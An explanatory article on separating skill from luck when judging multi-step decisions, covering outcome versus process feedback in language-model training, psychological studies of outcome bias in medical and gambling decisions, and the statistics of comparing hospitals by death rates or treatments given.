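# Luck and skill in feedback on multi-step decisions: judging by results and judging by steps

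## How a result divides into skill and luck

Feedback on a multi-step decision is information about a series of linked choices that helps a person or machine do better next time. For example, a doctor orders a test, reads it, picks a treatment and adjusts the dose. A poker player bets over several rounds, and a language model works through algebra line by line. Each sequence ends in a result, and anyone trying to improve the next attempt has to work out what to praise and what to correct. Psychologists, statisticians, decision analysts and machine-learning researchers have all studied this problem, mostly under different names.

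*Outcome feedback* is a judgement or reward that depends only on how the whole sequence ended. *Process feedback* is a judgement or reward for each step, based on the step itself and what the decider knew when taking it. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) uses nearly these definitions for language models. Outcome-based training supervises the final result, and process-based training supervises every step of the reasoning, including the last one, which states the answer.

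Outcome feedback usually takes less work to give, since somebody only has to look at the end result. But that result depends on chance as well as on the steps, and a single verdict covers all the steps at once. Working out which steps were responsible for a final result is the problem of *credit assignment*, a term that dates from the early 1960s. The problem gets harder as sequences grow. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, cites a software-engineering set-up in which the model took about 64 turns and processed some 131,000 tokens (word fragments) per task, then received a single verdict of success or failure.

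### Good decisions and good results

Decision analysts, who advise on choices under uncertainty, treat the difference between a good decision and a good result as elementary. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) quotes one of them, Edwards: "A decision is therefore a bet", to be rated on the stakes and the odds. In poker, according to the National Academies' guide for transport officials, *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), the correct play is the one with the best chance of winning, even if that chance is only 51%. A player who makes that play a hundred times should expect to lose about 49 times.

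A decision can be good or bad, and so can its result, which gives four combinations. The names below come from the statistician Mark Otto in *Winning Isn't the Only Thing* (Amstat News, 2026).

| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| **Good decision** | Deserved win | Bad beat |
| **Bad decision** | Dumb luck | Just deserts |

Poker players call it "resulting" when someone reads this table by column and counts everything on the left as well played. Otto thinks the cases in the bottom-left cell do the most harm, because the decider is rewarded before anyone notices that the decision was poor. Psychologists call the same mistake *outcome bias* when the judge already knows everything the decider knew.

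That last condition matters because results can be good evidence when the judge knows less than the decider did. Baron and Hershey give two ways this happens. A bad result may suggest that the decider had reason to expect it. The judge can also learn the odds from the results of a run of similar decisions, just as someone can learn how many red cards a deck holds by drawing from it, unless they already know the deck is an ordinary one.

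The table only helps a judge who already knows which row a decision belongs in, and Otto admits that this can be hard to tell. His example is a year in which a wildlife-management model prescribed generous duck hunting despite a drought. The technical team went along with it, the regulators then chose not to use their full seasons, and Otto is still not sure whether the decision was sound or lucky. A decision with several steps may also belong in both rows at once, as when a poor opening is followed by two sound moves. Judging such a sequence requires a number for each step and another for each piece of luck, all on a common scale.

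### Policy, value and advantage

An invented task with three steps shows where the numbers come from. At each step, the decider can act soundly or poorly. A sound step succeeds with probability 0.9 and a poor step with probability 0.6. If any step fails, the attempt fails. The result is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

A *policy* is the rule or habit by which a decider chooses a step in each situation. For Uesato and colleagues, it is a language model that produces the next step from the problem and the steps so far. For a surgeon, it might be a mixture of training and temperament. The three-step task uses a crude reference policy that chooses a sound or a poor step with equal probability each time. A step under this policy therefore survives with probability 0.75, the average of 0.9 for a sound step and 0.6 for a poor one.

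The *value* of a situation is the average final result if the decider follows a stated policy from there to the end. With one step to go, the coin-tosser's value is 0.75. With two to go it is 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625, and at the start, with three to go, it is 0.422.

The *advantage* of a step is how much that step raises or lowers the expected final result compared with the policy's average step. A poor first step survives with probability 0.6 and leads to a situation worth 0.5625, so the expected result after choosing it is 0.6 × 0.5625 = 0.3375. The starting value was 0.422, so the poor step's advantage is 0.3375 − 0.422, or about −0.084. The sound alternative has an advantage of +0.084. The coin picks each step half the time, so the two advantages average to zero. The earlier paper *Direct Advantage Estimation* (2021) starts from the general fact that advantages, weighted by how often the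 policy takes each step, sum to zero in every situation.

Value and advantage both concern prospects of success, whereas *step validity* is whether a step is correct in itself. A correct line of algebra can bring the solver no closer to the answer, and a solver who tends to catch mistakes can still be likely to reach the answer after a wrong line. Process feedback may grade steps on their validity or on the prospects of success, so it matters which one a given grader uses.

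### The identity

Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, showed that these quantities account for every result exactly. Their version allows for rewards along the way and for discounting, which gives later rewards less weight. The argument takes a few lines when there is a single result at the end and no discounting.

Write Vₜ for the value of the situation before step t, and Qₜ for the expected final result once the decider has chosen step t but before chance has acted on it. The advantage of the step is

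Aₜ = Qₜ − Vₜ.

Then chance acts. The patient responds to the drug or does not, the next card falls, and the decider is in a new situation with value Vₜ₊₁. The *luck term* is how much that event moved the expected final result away from its average:

Lₜ = Vₜ₊₁ − Qₜ.

Adding the two lines makes Qₜ drop out, which leaves Aₜ + Lₜ = Vₜ₊₁ − Vₜ. Each step and its luck together make up the change in value from one situation to the next. Summed over the whole sequence, the intermediate values cancel in pairs, and only the last and the first remain. The last value is simply the result R, since nothing is left to happen. So, for a sequence of T steps,

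R = V₁ + (A₁ + … + A_T) + (L₁ + … + L_T).

The result equals the starting value, plus the sum of the advantages, which Pan and Schölkopf call skill, plus the sum of the terms they call luck. Without chance, the luck terms are all zero, and the advantages alone explain why one attempt went better than another.

Pan and Schölkopf derive the luck term by treating each move as two. The decider picks a step, and then an imaginary player called nature picks what happens next. Nature has no aims, and its policy is the fixed probabilities of what follows a given step in a given situation. Because nature counts as a player, its moves have advantages too, and the advantage of each one equals the luck term above.

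This explains why luck terms average zero, since any player's advantages average zero under that player's own policy, and nature always follows its own policy. The definitions also imply it. Qₜ is the average of Vₜ₊₁ over everything that could happen after the step, so the gaps between Vₜ₊₁ and Qₜ must cancel on average, whatever step the decider took and however skilled the decider is.

The advantages of a decider who departs from the reference policy need not average zero. Somebody who always acts soundly in the three-step task succeeds with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, and their advantages add up to 0.307 on average, which is their margin over the coin-tosser's 0.422. Over many attempts the luck averages out and the advantages remain, which is a fair reason for calling them skill.

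### One episode in full

Suppose the decider takes a poor first step, then two sound ones, and succeeds.

| Step | Choice | Value before | Expected result once chosen | Value after chance acts | Advantage | Luck term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Poor | 0.422 | 0.3375 | 0.5625 | −0.084 | +0.225 |
| 2 | Sound | 0.5625 | 0.675 | 0.75 | +0.1125 | +0.075 |
| 3 | Sound | 0.75 | 0.9 | 1 | +0.15 | +0.1 |

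The starting value is 0.422, the advantages sum to +0.178, and the luck terms sum to +0.4. These add up to the result, 1. The largest entry is the luck term right after the poor first step, when the attempt had a 40% chance of ending but continued.

Outcome feedback contains none of this detail. The natural way to turn a result into credit is to subtract the result expected at the start, here 1 − 0.422 = +0.578, and give every step that same credit. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method for training language models, works this way. The model attempts the same problem several times, and each attempt's score is its result minus the group's average. All the actions in an attempt then share that score, as Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) point out in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*. In the example, sharing credit this way gives the poor first step +0.578, which has the wrong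 size and sign because the step's true advantage is −0.084.

Such cases are common. In a thousand attempts by the coin-tosser, about 422 succeed, and 169 of those successes (two in five) began with a poor step. Another 247 attempts began with a sound step but failed.

### What counts as skill

The split between skill and luck depends heavily on the reference policy. If the same episode is measured against a policy that always acts soundly, the starting value is 0.729. The poor first step has an advantage of −0.243, the two sound steps have advantages of zero because the policy would have done the same, and the luck terms add up to +0.514. The starting value, advantages and luck terms again total 1. The decider's overall skill is now negative, though it was slightly positive when measured against the coin-tosser, and good luck more than made up for the poor step. Both accounts are correct,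 so a claim that a result was "mostly luck" is incomplete unless it names the reference policy.

The split also depends on what the decider could see. In Pan and Schölkopf (2026), *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the same identity holds when the true situation is partly hidden, as long as every value is based on the decider's observations so far. The luck term then covers everything the decider learns after the step, including facts that were already settled. If a patient has an unrecorded allergy, the bad reaction counts as bad luck for the prescriber even though nothing random happened that day. This fits the common intuition that we should judge a decision by what the decider knew at the time.

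The identity counts the effect of the chosen steps as skill, whether or not any thought went into choosing them. If a decider tosses a coin and it happens to choose the better step, the gain counts as skill, since the step raised the expected result. Cloud and Laber (2020), in *Variance decompositions for extensive-form games*, ran into a related problem. They also treated chance as a player, and asked how much of the variance in a game's results (the average squared distance from the mean) comes from chance events alone. For human players' hands against the poker program DeepStack, this share was usually between 0% and 2%. They warn against concluding that a hand of poker involves little luck. Their measure leaves out the players' own random choices, so Rock Paper Scissors between two players who choose at random would contain no luck. It also averages out the interplay between the cards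 and how people play them. The luck terms in the identity include that interplay, because each one starts from the step the decider actually took, but they still leave out the decider's own coin toss.

### Noise in the single case

A credit of +0.578 for a step worth −0.084 is wrong for that one episode, but the credit is right on average. Of all the episodes in which the coin-tosser opens poorly, a fraction 0.3375 succeed and receive +0.578, and the rest fail and receive −0.422. The average credit is 0.3375 − 0.422 = −0.084, which is exactly the advantage. This follows from the identity, in which the result minus the starting value equals the first step's advantage plus its luck, plus the later advantages and the later luck. Everything except the first step's advantage averages to zero as long as the later steps come from the reference policy.

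Statisticians distinguish *noise*, which scatters individual measurements around the right answer and shrinks with averaging, from *bias*, which shifts the average and remains however much data is collected. Outcome feedback in this task has a lot of noise but no bias.

How much averaging does it take? Among episodes with a poor first step the result is 1 with probability 0.3375 and 0 otherwise, so the credit has a standard deviation of √(0.3375 × 0.6625) ≈ 0.473. A 95% confidence interval around the average of n such credits extends 1.96 × 0.473/√n to each side. For an average that falls on the true −0.084, the interval excludes zero only once

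n > (1.96 × 0.473 / 0.0844)² ≈ 120.

So it takes about 120 episodes containing the poor first step, or about 240 in all, since the coin-tosser opens poorly only half the time. Even this count is optimistic. It assumes that the starting value is known, and because a sample's average will often fall nearer to zero than the true figure, 120 such episodes give only about a one in two chance of a clear result. An 80% chance takes roughly 250 episodes with the poor step. These figures are for a large mistake, which cuts the chance of survival from 90% to 60%, in a task with only three steps.

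We can also use the identity to split the noise by source. About 92% of the variance in the first step's credit comes from luck, and the other 8% comes from the decider's own later choices. If we split the same variance by time instead, only a third comes from the chance event right after the first step, and two thirds from everything that follows. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023) uses the same idea in a simplified setting where the time steps are independent of one another. In that setting, rewards from later steps don't depend on the present choice, so they add only noise to its estimated advantage, and a longer horizon adds more noise.

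Wei and colleagues show that, for results between 0 and 1, the variance of the training signal from one episode rises at most in proportion to the number of steps. The number of episodes needed may rise in proportion too, provided that the signal does not weaken as the sequence gets longer. It does weaken when the three-step task is lengthened, because a longer chain will probably fail somewhere whatever the first step was. With ten steps and the same odds, the task needs about 1,300 episodes instead of 120.

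A judge who knew the values could credit the first step with the change in value straight after it, ignore everything later, and reach the same confidence with far fewer episodes, about 41. A judge who could also work out the expected result of the step before chance acted would need only one. The same knowledge could be used to correct the final score by subtracting the estimated luck terms, which gives a *luck-adjusted result*. *AIVAT* (2016), a technique for evaluating poker programs, makes corrections of this kind without introducing bias.

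### Where bias comes in

Outside invented tasks, someone has to estimate the values, and the estimates may be wrong. Wei and colleagues studied the tradeoff between noise and bias in using a *critic*, a model trained to estimate values during learning. Using a critic to credit steps reduces noise, but its errors introduce bias. The expected squared error of the training signal is the squared bias plus the variance divided by the number of episodes in a batch, so larger batches reduce the variance term but not the bias. A method with a critic should therefore do better on small batches, while one that uses only results should catch up on large ones.

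That is roughly what they found over more than 1,200 training runs. In one set of runs, the learner controlled a simulated pendulum and received its reward only at the end of each episode. When episodes lasted 5 actions, the results-only method beat a method that relied heavily on its critic once batches contained at least 4 episodes. With 25 actions it needed batches of 256 episodes, and with 200 actions it needed 65,536. On a harder task, a simulated running robot with 200 actions per episode, methods that relied less heavily on the critic still beat the results-only method at the largest batch size tested. Being unbiased in the long run is therefore of little use to a learner that can't collect enough episodes.

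Outcome feedback can also be biased when the conditions behind the three-step calculation fail. One condition was that the later steps come from the reference policy. Suppose the records come from someone who opens poorly and then always acts soundly. These episodes succeed with probability 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.486, compared with 0.422 for the coin-tosser, so the poor opening receives average feedback of +0.064. This average includes the effect of the sound steps that followed, and collecting more episodes would not remove the bias.

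The identity holds for any episode, whoever produced it, so it can be used to correct the result. The later sound steps contribute advantages of 0.1485 on average, and subtracting them from 0.064 recovers −0.084. Pan and Schölkopf (2024) tested such corrections on MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games, using recorded play from earlier versions of the learner. In the games without chance, leaving out the correction for the learner's own later actions clearly hurt performance. In the games with chance, a method that corrected for both actions and luck did best, one that corrected only for actions came next, and one that corrected for neither came last. The comparison held the rest of the learning system fixed, so it is good evidence that both corrections improve performance, though the games are small.

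The repair depends on *coverage*, which is how well the recorded data include the situations and steps that a new policy would meet. Pan and Schölkopf (2026) prove that their method uniquely determines the advantages and luck terms if every history the new policy could produce also had some chance of appearing in the records. Without that coverage, different answers fit the data equally well. For example, if every recorded opening was sound and later steps were chosen by coin toss, the data fix the average result after a sound opening at 0.506, but not how much of that is starting value and how much is the advantage of the sound step.

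Hidden circumstances can make it impossible to tell from the records even whether a step deserves positive or negative credit. In a construction by Zhang, a decider takes step A when an unrecorded condition is present and step B when it is absent, and always succeeds. Two different worlds would produce these same records. In one, A always works and B fails when the condition is present, so A is the better step. In the other, B always works and A fails when the condition is absent, so B is better. To compare steps fairly from records, the choice of step among cases with the same recorded circumstances must be unrelated to how the case would have turned out under either step, and both steps must have had some chance of being taken.

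An experimenter can avoid the problem by restoring the same situation and trying each step from there. Zhang shows that if both branches then continue under the same policy and the same scoring, the average difference in their results is an unbiased estimate of the difference the step made. A *replay* is a fresh continuation of this kind, from a given step to the end. Restoring the situation is not simple even for a language model, because feeding in the same text again does not quite reproduce the model's internal state and does not restore a web page or database that the model has since changed. Zhang therefore recommends running supposedly identical branches several times to measure how much they differ before changing any step.

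## Surgeons judged by whether the patient lived

A judge who knows the odds a decision-maker faced can rate the decision without knowing its outcome. But most judges do know the outcome, and people have long complained that this sways them. In *Logic or the Art of Thinking*, a French textbook of 1662, Arnauld and Nicole called it a weakness and an injustice to blame prudent people for bad consequences that came about by chance or that they could not have foreseen. They summarized the faulty inference as "Some people were not successful; therefore they were wrong." They compared people who reason this way to astrologers, who always manage to find the position of the stars that produced an event once they know it has happened.

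Baron and Hershey opened their 1988 paper with this passage, which they credited to Arnauld alone. In five experiments, they tested whether people still judge a decision by its result when they know everything the decision-maker knew.

### The bypass operation

In the first experiment, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite choice inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable), where 0 meant that the decision and its opposite were equally good. The instructions reminded them to rate the decision itself and the thinking behind it.

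In one case, a 55-year-old man had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of people who have this operation die from it. His physician decided to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeded, and in the other the man died.

The students rated the physician's decision 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. But the physician chose surgery at the same odds in both versions. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, the expected result of that choice was 0.92 either way. Only the luck term differed, at +0.08 when the man lived and −0.92 when he died.

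| Decision the students rated | After success | After failure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart surgery, physician decides | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.90 |
| Heart surgery, patient decides | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Liver surgery, physician decides | 0.45 | −0.30 | 0.75 |
| Liver surgery, patient decides | 1.05 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Ordering a worthless test before giving an antibiotic | 1.15 | 1.20 | −0.05 |
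| Choosing between two tests, disease A indicated | −0.07 | −1.30 | 1.23 |
| Choosing between two tests, disease B indicated | −0.22 | −1.35 | 1.13 |

The average difference over the seven pairs was 0.70. Students rated the successful version higher in 44.3% of comparisons and the failed version higher in 9.3%, and gave both the same rating in the rest. The share of equal ratings is probably too high, because every student saw both versions and many said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it.

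The last two rows are especially useful because they have a correct answer. The patient has one of two equally likely diseases, and the physician picks one of two tests and then treats whichever disease it indicates. Treatment always cures disease A but cures disease B only one time in three. The first test is better at detecting A, and the second at detecting B. Given the stated accuracies, either test leads to a cure about 59% of the time, so the right rating for choosing the first test is 0. The students' average ratings were close to 0 after a cure and more than a point too harsh after a failure.

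Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether they should have taken results into account. Seven said no and one was unsure, but the seven had still rated the successful versions higher. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the results, but all four had rated the successful versions higher, by between 0.29 and 1.43 points on average.

### Cancer tests, roulette wheels and card decks

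The second experiment repeated the surgery cases with 41 students and a finer scale, from −30 to 30, and added decisions about whether to test for a cancer. Good results raised the ratings by about 5 points when a physician chose surgery, 4 when the patient chose it, and 3.5 for the testing decisions. One possible explanation is that a death on the operating table draws attention to the arguments against operating. To test this, Baron and Hershey had the students rate how much each argument mattered. Whether the result was good or bad shifted those ratings in the expected direction for physicians' surgery decisions but not for patients' decisions or the cancer tests, so attention can explain only part of the effect.

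The third experiment used gambles for money instead of medical decisions. In one case, a man can take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. The students were to assume that a fair roulette wheel settled every gamble and that the man knew nothing more than they did. They rated his choice to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Across all such pairs the difference was 9.9 points, about twice as large as for surgery on the same scale. The gamble's result affected ratings even when the man declined it. Students rated taking the safe $200 at 15.1 if the wheel showed he would have won nothing by gambling, and at 9.3 if it showed he would have won $300.

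Students might reasonably judge a physician by the result if they thought it reflected surgical skill, or that the physician knew more than the vignette mentioned. The fourth experiment tried to rule out both possibilities. The physician only made the decision, the staff of a large hospital carried it out, and the instructions stated that the physician had no further relevant information. The analysis of each rating also excluded students who said that results ought to count towards it. The 29 students still rated decisions 2.9 points higher after good results. On a separate scale from 0 to 100, they also rated the lucky physicians' likely future competence 3.4 points higher. Some of the students who defended using results treated luck as a lasting trait, and one wrote that a good result showed the physician "has good luck with his decisions."

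In the fifth experiment, no participant saw the same case with two different endings, and judging by results identified the wrong person. The 111 participants, students in a class Baron taught, imagined another student choosing a deck of cards for both of them. A red card won each of them $20 and a black card won nothing. One deck was ordinary, half red and half black, and the other was a "mystery deck" whose mix was unknown. In two of the four versions, the other student drew from the mystery deck first and then switched to the ordinary one. The student won both times in one of these versions and lost both times in the other.

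Switching was a mistake for the winner but sensible for the loser. If every proportion of red cards is equally likely at the start, drawing one red card raises the chance that the next is red to two in three, and drawing one black card lowers it to one in three. The winner therefore gave up a two-in-three chance for an even one, while the loser improved a one-in-three chance to an even one. Participants still became more willing to let the winner choose for them (13 more willing, 1 less) and less willing to let the loser (3 more willing, 12 less).

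### Later studies, with larger samples and with doctors

Samples of 20 to 41 students give only rough estimates of an effect's size. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people recruited online, after publicly registering their hypotheses and planned analyses. The versions differed in whether the physician or the patient made the decision and whether the operation succeeded. Each person read only one version, so nobody could remember an earlier answer and repeat it.

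Ratings of the physician's decision averaged 1.81 after success and 0.45 after failure, and ratings of the patient's decision averaged 1.76 and 0.90. Psychologists often express such gaps as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual ratings. Here *d* was 1.10 for the physician and 0.77 for the patient, compared with 0.53 and 0.21 for the same cases in the 1988 study. The two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, because the designs differ. The replication also made participants confirm whether the operation had succeeded before rating the decision, which may have drawn attention to the result. Neither study included a group that never learned the result, so their results can't separate how much success raises a rating from how much failure lowers it.

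Ethical concerns, rather than luck, may explain some of the gap in ratings of the physician's decision. When asked to explain their ratings, 29 people in the group where the physician's operation failed raised such concerns, mostly that the patient should have made the choice, compared with 16 in the group where it succeeded. The gap in ratings of the patient's own decision is a better estimate of the effect of luck, because almost nobody raised ethical concerns there.

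The replication also complicates the finding that people judge by results even when they think they shouldn't. Only 44 participants said that results should not count. They still showed the bias, with average ratings of 1.71 after success and 0.96 after failure (*d* = 0.64), although with so few people the true effect could be anywhere from small to large. Most of the others thought that results *should* count, and the average answer was above 4 on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). Participants answered this question after giving their ratings, so some may have been justifying them. Still, many people appear to judge by results because they think it right, while the students of 1988 mostly rejected the practice.

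In *Individual Differences, Expertise and Outcome Bias in Medical Decision Making*, Liaw, Welsh and colleagues (2019) asked 181 American doctors and medical students to rate decisions in six coin bets and three stories about surgery. In the bets, a friend turned down a certain $10 to gamble on the toss, sometimes wisely and sometimes not. On each set of questions, 86 of the 181 rated decisions higher when they ended well. People who showed this bias in the bets also tended to show it in the surgery stories (a correlation of 0.38).

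Senior staff showed less of this bias. On the bets, scored from −12 to 12, students averaged 1.8 and attending physicians (fully qualified senior doctors) averaged 0.6. On the surgery stories the averages were 1.2 and 0.3, but there the differences between career levels narrowly missed statistical significance. The stories also described three different patients, so the ratings may reflect differences between the patients as well as the results. According to the paper's summary, both age and seniority reduced the bias, but in its regressions only seniority did, and older participants showed more bias than younger ones at the same career level. The age data look unreliable, because an implausible number of students chose "56+", and the regressions explain only about a tenth of the variation between people. Liaw and colleagues suggest that senior doctors may have learned to discount results,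 or may be more confident in their first opinion and slower to change it.

Experienced doctors show the bias too. *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* describes a June 2023 study in which 62 experienced family doctors who supervise trainees at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam scored trainees' diagnostic decisions in six ambiguous cases. Each case had two versions, which differed only in a final sentence about how the patient fared. The average score was 6.26 out of 10 after a good result and 5.25 after a bad one, on a scale where 5 or less means insufficient. The supervisors also gave more criticism after bad results, although most of their comments were about the process. Feedback on a trainee's steps can therefore still be influenced by the patient's luck if the supervisor knows how the case ended.

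### When a result is proper evidence

A judge who knows less than the decider did can still fairly consider results. Baron and Hershey think that when a judge knows only that a decision ended in disaster, it is reasonable to presume that someone decided badly. The presumption is stronger when deciders have a motive to hide what they knew.

They illustrate the difficulty with an earlier study by Mitchell and Kalb, in which nurses read about a colleague who had left a patient's bed railing down. The nurses judged the colleague more responsible when the patient fell out of bed. That could be a bias, but it could also be a sensible inference, because a fall suggests that the patient was confused or restless, which the colleague could have seen and the nurses could not. Judging responsibility also differs from judging the quality of a decision, since punishing people more for worse harm may set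 a clearer precedent even when everyone knows what they were thinking.

Courts have traditionally tried to keep jurors from giving results too much weight when judging a defendant's decision. In *Hindsight Evidence*, Wittlin (2016) argues that a bad result can be legitimate evidence of a bad decision, and offers a framework for deciding how much weight that evidence deserves and whether a jury should hear it.

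The other exception is learning the odds from the results of a series of similar decisions, as a surgeon might learn the death rate of a new operation. Even then, the surgeon could not have used an operation's result when deciding whether to perform it.

In 1992, Hershey and Baron used these exceptions to object that other researchers' studies of judging by results had not shown the practice to be a bias. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that researchers can study how people judge by results without first settling whether people are wrong to do so.

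### Whether the ratings can be defended

Suppose a student reading the bypass case suspects that the physician privately knew more about this patient. For example, the physician might have known the man's own risk of death, which was equally likely to be 4% or 12%, giving the stated average of 8%. If the patient dies, the chance that the risk was 12% rises from one half to three quarters, because 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.04) = 0.75. The student's best estimate of the risk that the physician knowingly accepted then rises from 8% to 10%. If the patient survives, the estimate falls only slightly, to 7.8%.

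A rise in risk from 8% to 10% hardly weakens the case for surgery. The man can expect 10 more years without the operation and 15 if he has it and survives. Surgery therefore gives him 13.8 years on average at a risk of 8% and 13.5 at a risk of 10%, and its average stays above 10 years until the risk reaches one in three. Someone who dreads an early death might set the limit much lower, but they should have disliked the operation in both versions. To justify a fall from 0.85 to −0.05, a student would have to suspect that some physicians knowingly operate at far worse odds than those in the vignette.

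Hidden knowledge may still account for some of the effect in the medical cases. In the first experiment, results mattered more when physicians decided than when patients did, and physicians are more likely to have private medical knowledge. The fourth experiment explicitly ruled out such knowledge, and in the two surgery cases it shared with the second experiment, the difference fell from about 5 points to under 3. But the samples were small, and the fourth experiment also left out the people who approved of using results.

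Judging by results is much harder to defend in the money gambles. With a fair wheel and stated odds, the man could have no private knowledge and nobody could learn anything about the next spin, yet these cases produced the largest differences. In the card experiment, participants could learn something from a result, and it favoured the loser. Baron and Hershey accept that some participants may have disbelieved the instructions, but regard the resulting judgements as biased unless those participants had good reason for disbelief.

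Liaw and colleagues' bets are weaker evidence here because the text never stated that the coin was fair. A participant who was unsure could treat a loss as a small sign that the coin favoured tails. Liaw and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest that stating clearly that the coin was fair might reduce the bias.

### Hindsight bias

*Hindsight bias* is the tendency to judge an event as having been more likely once we know it happened. Fischhoff demonstrated this in 1975 by giving people a scenario and telling some of them how it ended. He asked those who knew the ending what probability someone who did not know it would have given it. They named higher probabilities than people who had not been told.

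Hindsight bias changes people's estimate of the odds, while outcome bias changes their rating of a decision even when the odds are fixed. Baron and Hershey stated the 8% risk so that they could measure outcome bias separately. Outside the laboratory nobody supplies that figure, and the two biases can add up. After a patient dies, a reviewer may overestimate how risky the operation looked beforehand and then mark the surgeon down further for the death itself.

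Some philosophers doubt that hindsight bias is an error. Hedden, in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, gives the example of a juror estimating how probable a derailment was, given what a railway company knew about a dangerous stretch of track. The juror may have misjudged that evidence. If a train did derail, any error is more likely to have been an underestimate, so it makes sense to raise the estimate somewhat. Gerken (2024), in *Assessing the Evidence for Outcome Bias and Hindsight Bias*, answers that psychologists often recognise this reasoning and design their studies around it, and that ample evidence for both biases remains. Hedden's argument applies best when the judge has to estimate the odds. It does little to justify marking a gambler down for losing when the judge knows the roulette wheel had an 80% chance of paying out.

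People also judge by results when real money is at stake. In *Understanding Outcome Bias*, Brownback and Kuhn (2019) paired players and let one, the agent, spend money to raise the other's chance of winning a prize. The other player saw exactly how much the agent had spent and could then pay to punish the agent. Players punished bad luck as heavily as a drop in spending of 1.4 standard deviations, and outsiders with no stake in the prize did the same. Outsiders who saw a single round also guessed that unlucky agents had spent less across all their rounds, but this effect was only as large as that of a quarter of a standard deviation in spending.

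When the players had to decide on punishment before learning whether they had won, their punishments responded twice as strongly to what the agent had spent. Knowing the result had distracted them from the decision. Withholding the result until the rating is in therefore seems a simple remedy, but people rarely choose it for themselves. When Brownback and Kuhn let players decide whether to see their luck first, nearly 90% looked if it was free, and 30% were willing to pay.

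## Hospitals compared by death rates or by treatments given

It is hard to judge a patient's care from a single death, but a hospital treats hundreds of patients with the same illness every year. Luck should start to average out over that many cases, which is one argument for comparing hospitals by their death rates, a type of *outcome measure*. The alternative is to use a *process measure*, which checks whether patients received the treatments they should have had, such as the share who got a recommended drug. Tinmouth, in *Unpacking quality indicators*, traces these terms to a 1966 paper by Avedis Donabedian.

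In the early 1990s the Scottish Office published death rates for individual hospitals, and doctors argued over what the figures meant. In *Detecting differences in quality of care*, Mant and Hicks (1995) asked how many patients would be needed to detect worse care by comparing death rates, and how many by auditing treatments.

### Two imaginary hospitals

Mant and Hicks chose conditions that favor comparing hospitals by death rate. Their hospitals, A and B, each serve 300,000 people and admit 450 heart-attack patients a year. The patients are alike in age, social class and ethnic mix, and both hospitals diagnose heart attacks the same way. The hospitals differ only in how often they use treatments that work.

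Reviews of the research had identified four such treatments: aspirin, clot-dissolving drugs, beta-blockers (which slow the heart) and ACE inhibitors (which relax the blood vessels). Mant and Hicks took the proportion of deaths that each one prevented in trials, reduced it to allow for patients who could not have that treatment, and added the four effects together. They then applied the total to a hospital where 30% of patients die without any of the treatments, the worst figure in the Scottish data. Full use would bring mortality down to 14%, saving about 16 patients in every 100, or 74 lives a year for one hospital.

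Partial use of the treatments saves proportionately fewer patients. Full use lowers the death rate by 16 percentage points, so if hospital A uses none of the treatments and loses 30% of its patients, while hospital B loses 25%, B must be using them at about 31% of the full rate (5/16).

Mant and Hicks then calculated how many patients a statistical test would need to tell the hospitals apart. They chose a significance level of 5%, meaning two identical hospitals would appear to differ one time in twenty, and a power of 80%, meaning the test would detect a real difference of the stated size four times in five. In every row below, Hospital A has 30% mortality and uses none of the treatments.

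| Hospital B's mortality | Hospital B's use of the treatments | Time needed if deaths are compared | Time needed if treatments are audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 56% | 1 year | Under 2 weeks (12 patients per hospital) |
| 25% | 31% | About 3 years | About 3 weeks (27 patients per hospital) |
| 29% | 6% | 73 years | 4 months |

The last row represents one life saved per 100 patients. Mant and Hicks point out that this is twice the benefit found in a large trial of beta-blockers given early in a heart attack, where doctors had to treat 200 patients to save one life.

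### Why the death rate is so insensitive

In this model, 70 of every 100 patients would survive without treatment and 14 would die despite it, so treatment changes the outcome only for the other 16. A gap of 31 percentage points in treatment rates therefore produces a gap of 5 points in death rates.

The number of patients a test needs grows with the square of the factor by which the gap shrinks, so a gap 6.2 times smaller (31/5) needs about 38 times as many patients. Death rates and treatment rates also differ in how much they vary by chance. Hospital A's treatment rate is exactly zero and doesn't vary at all, which further reduces the number of patients needed to compare treatments. The standard formula for comparing two percentages, with a correction for small samples, gives about 1,290 patients per hospital for deaths and 27 for treatments, a ratio of 48.

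If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, a fully treated patient has an expected result of 0.86 and an untreated one 0.70, so treatment raises the expected result by 0.16. Luck is the actual result minus the expected one. For a treated patient it is either +0.14 or −0.86, with a standard deviation of 0.35, more than twice the effect of the treatment. Luck here includes how badly damaged the patient's heart was on arrival.

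Some of the assumptions make the death rate look like a better measure than it is. In the trials of aspirin and clot-dissolving drugs, 11% of untreated patients died. Mant and Hicks calculate that at that rate, full use of all four treatments would save 5.1 patients per 100 instead of 16. Detecting the same gap in treatment from deaths would then take about 13 years instead of three.

The comparison also favours the audit by assuming that Hospital A never uses the treatments, since a test can easily distinguish "never" from "occasionally". If the hospitals instead treat 50% and 56% of their patients, the same formula gives about 1,100 patients per hospital, or two and a half years of auditing instead of four months. The audit is still much faster than comparing deaths, which would take around 60 years, but for small differences between ordinary hospitals it is slower than the table suggests.

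### The audited step has to matter

Auditing treatments is useful only if the treatments are already known to work. Mant and Hicks call process measures inappropriate where no evidence links the process to a better outcome. For their two hospitals, the link holds by construction, because they calculated B's lower mortality from its use of the treatments.

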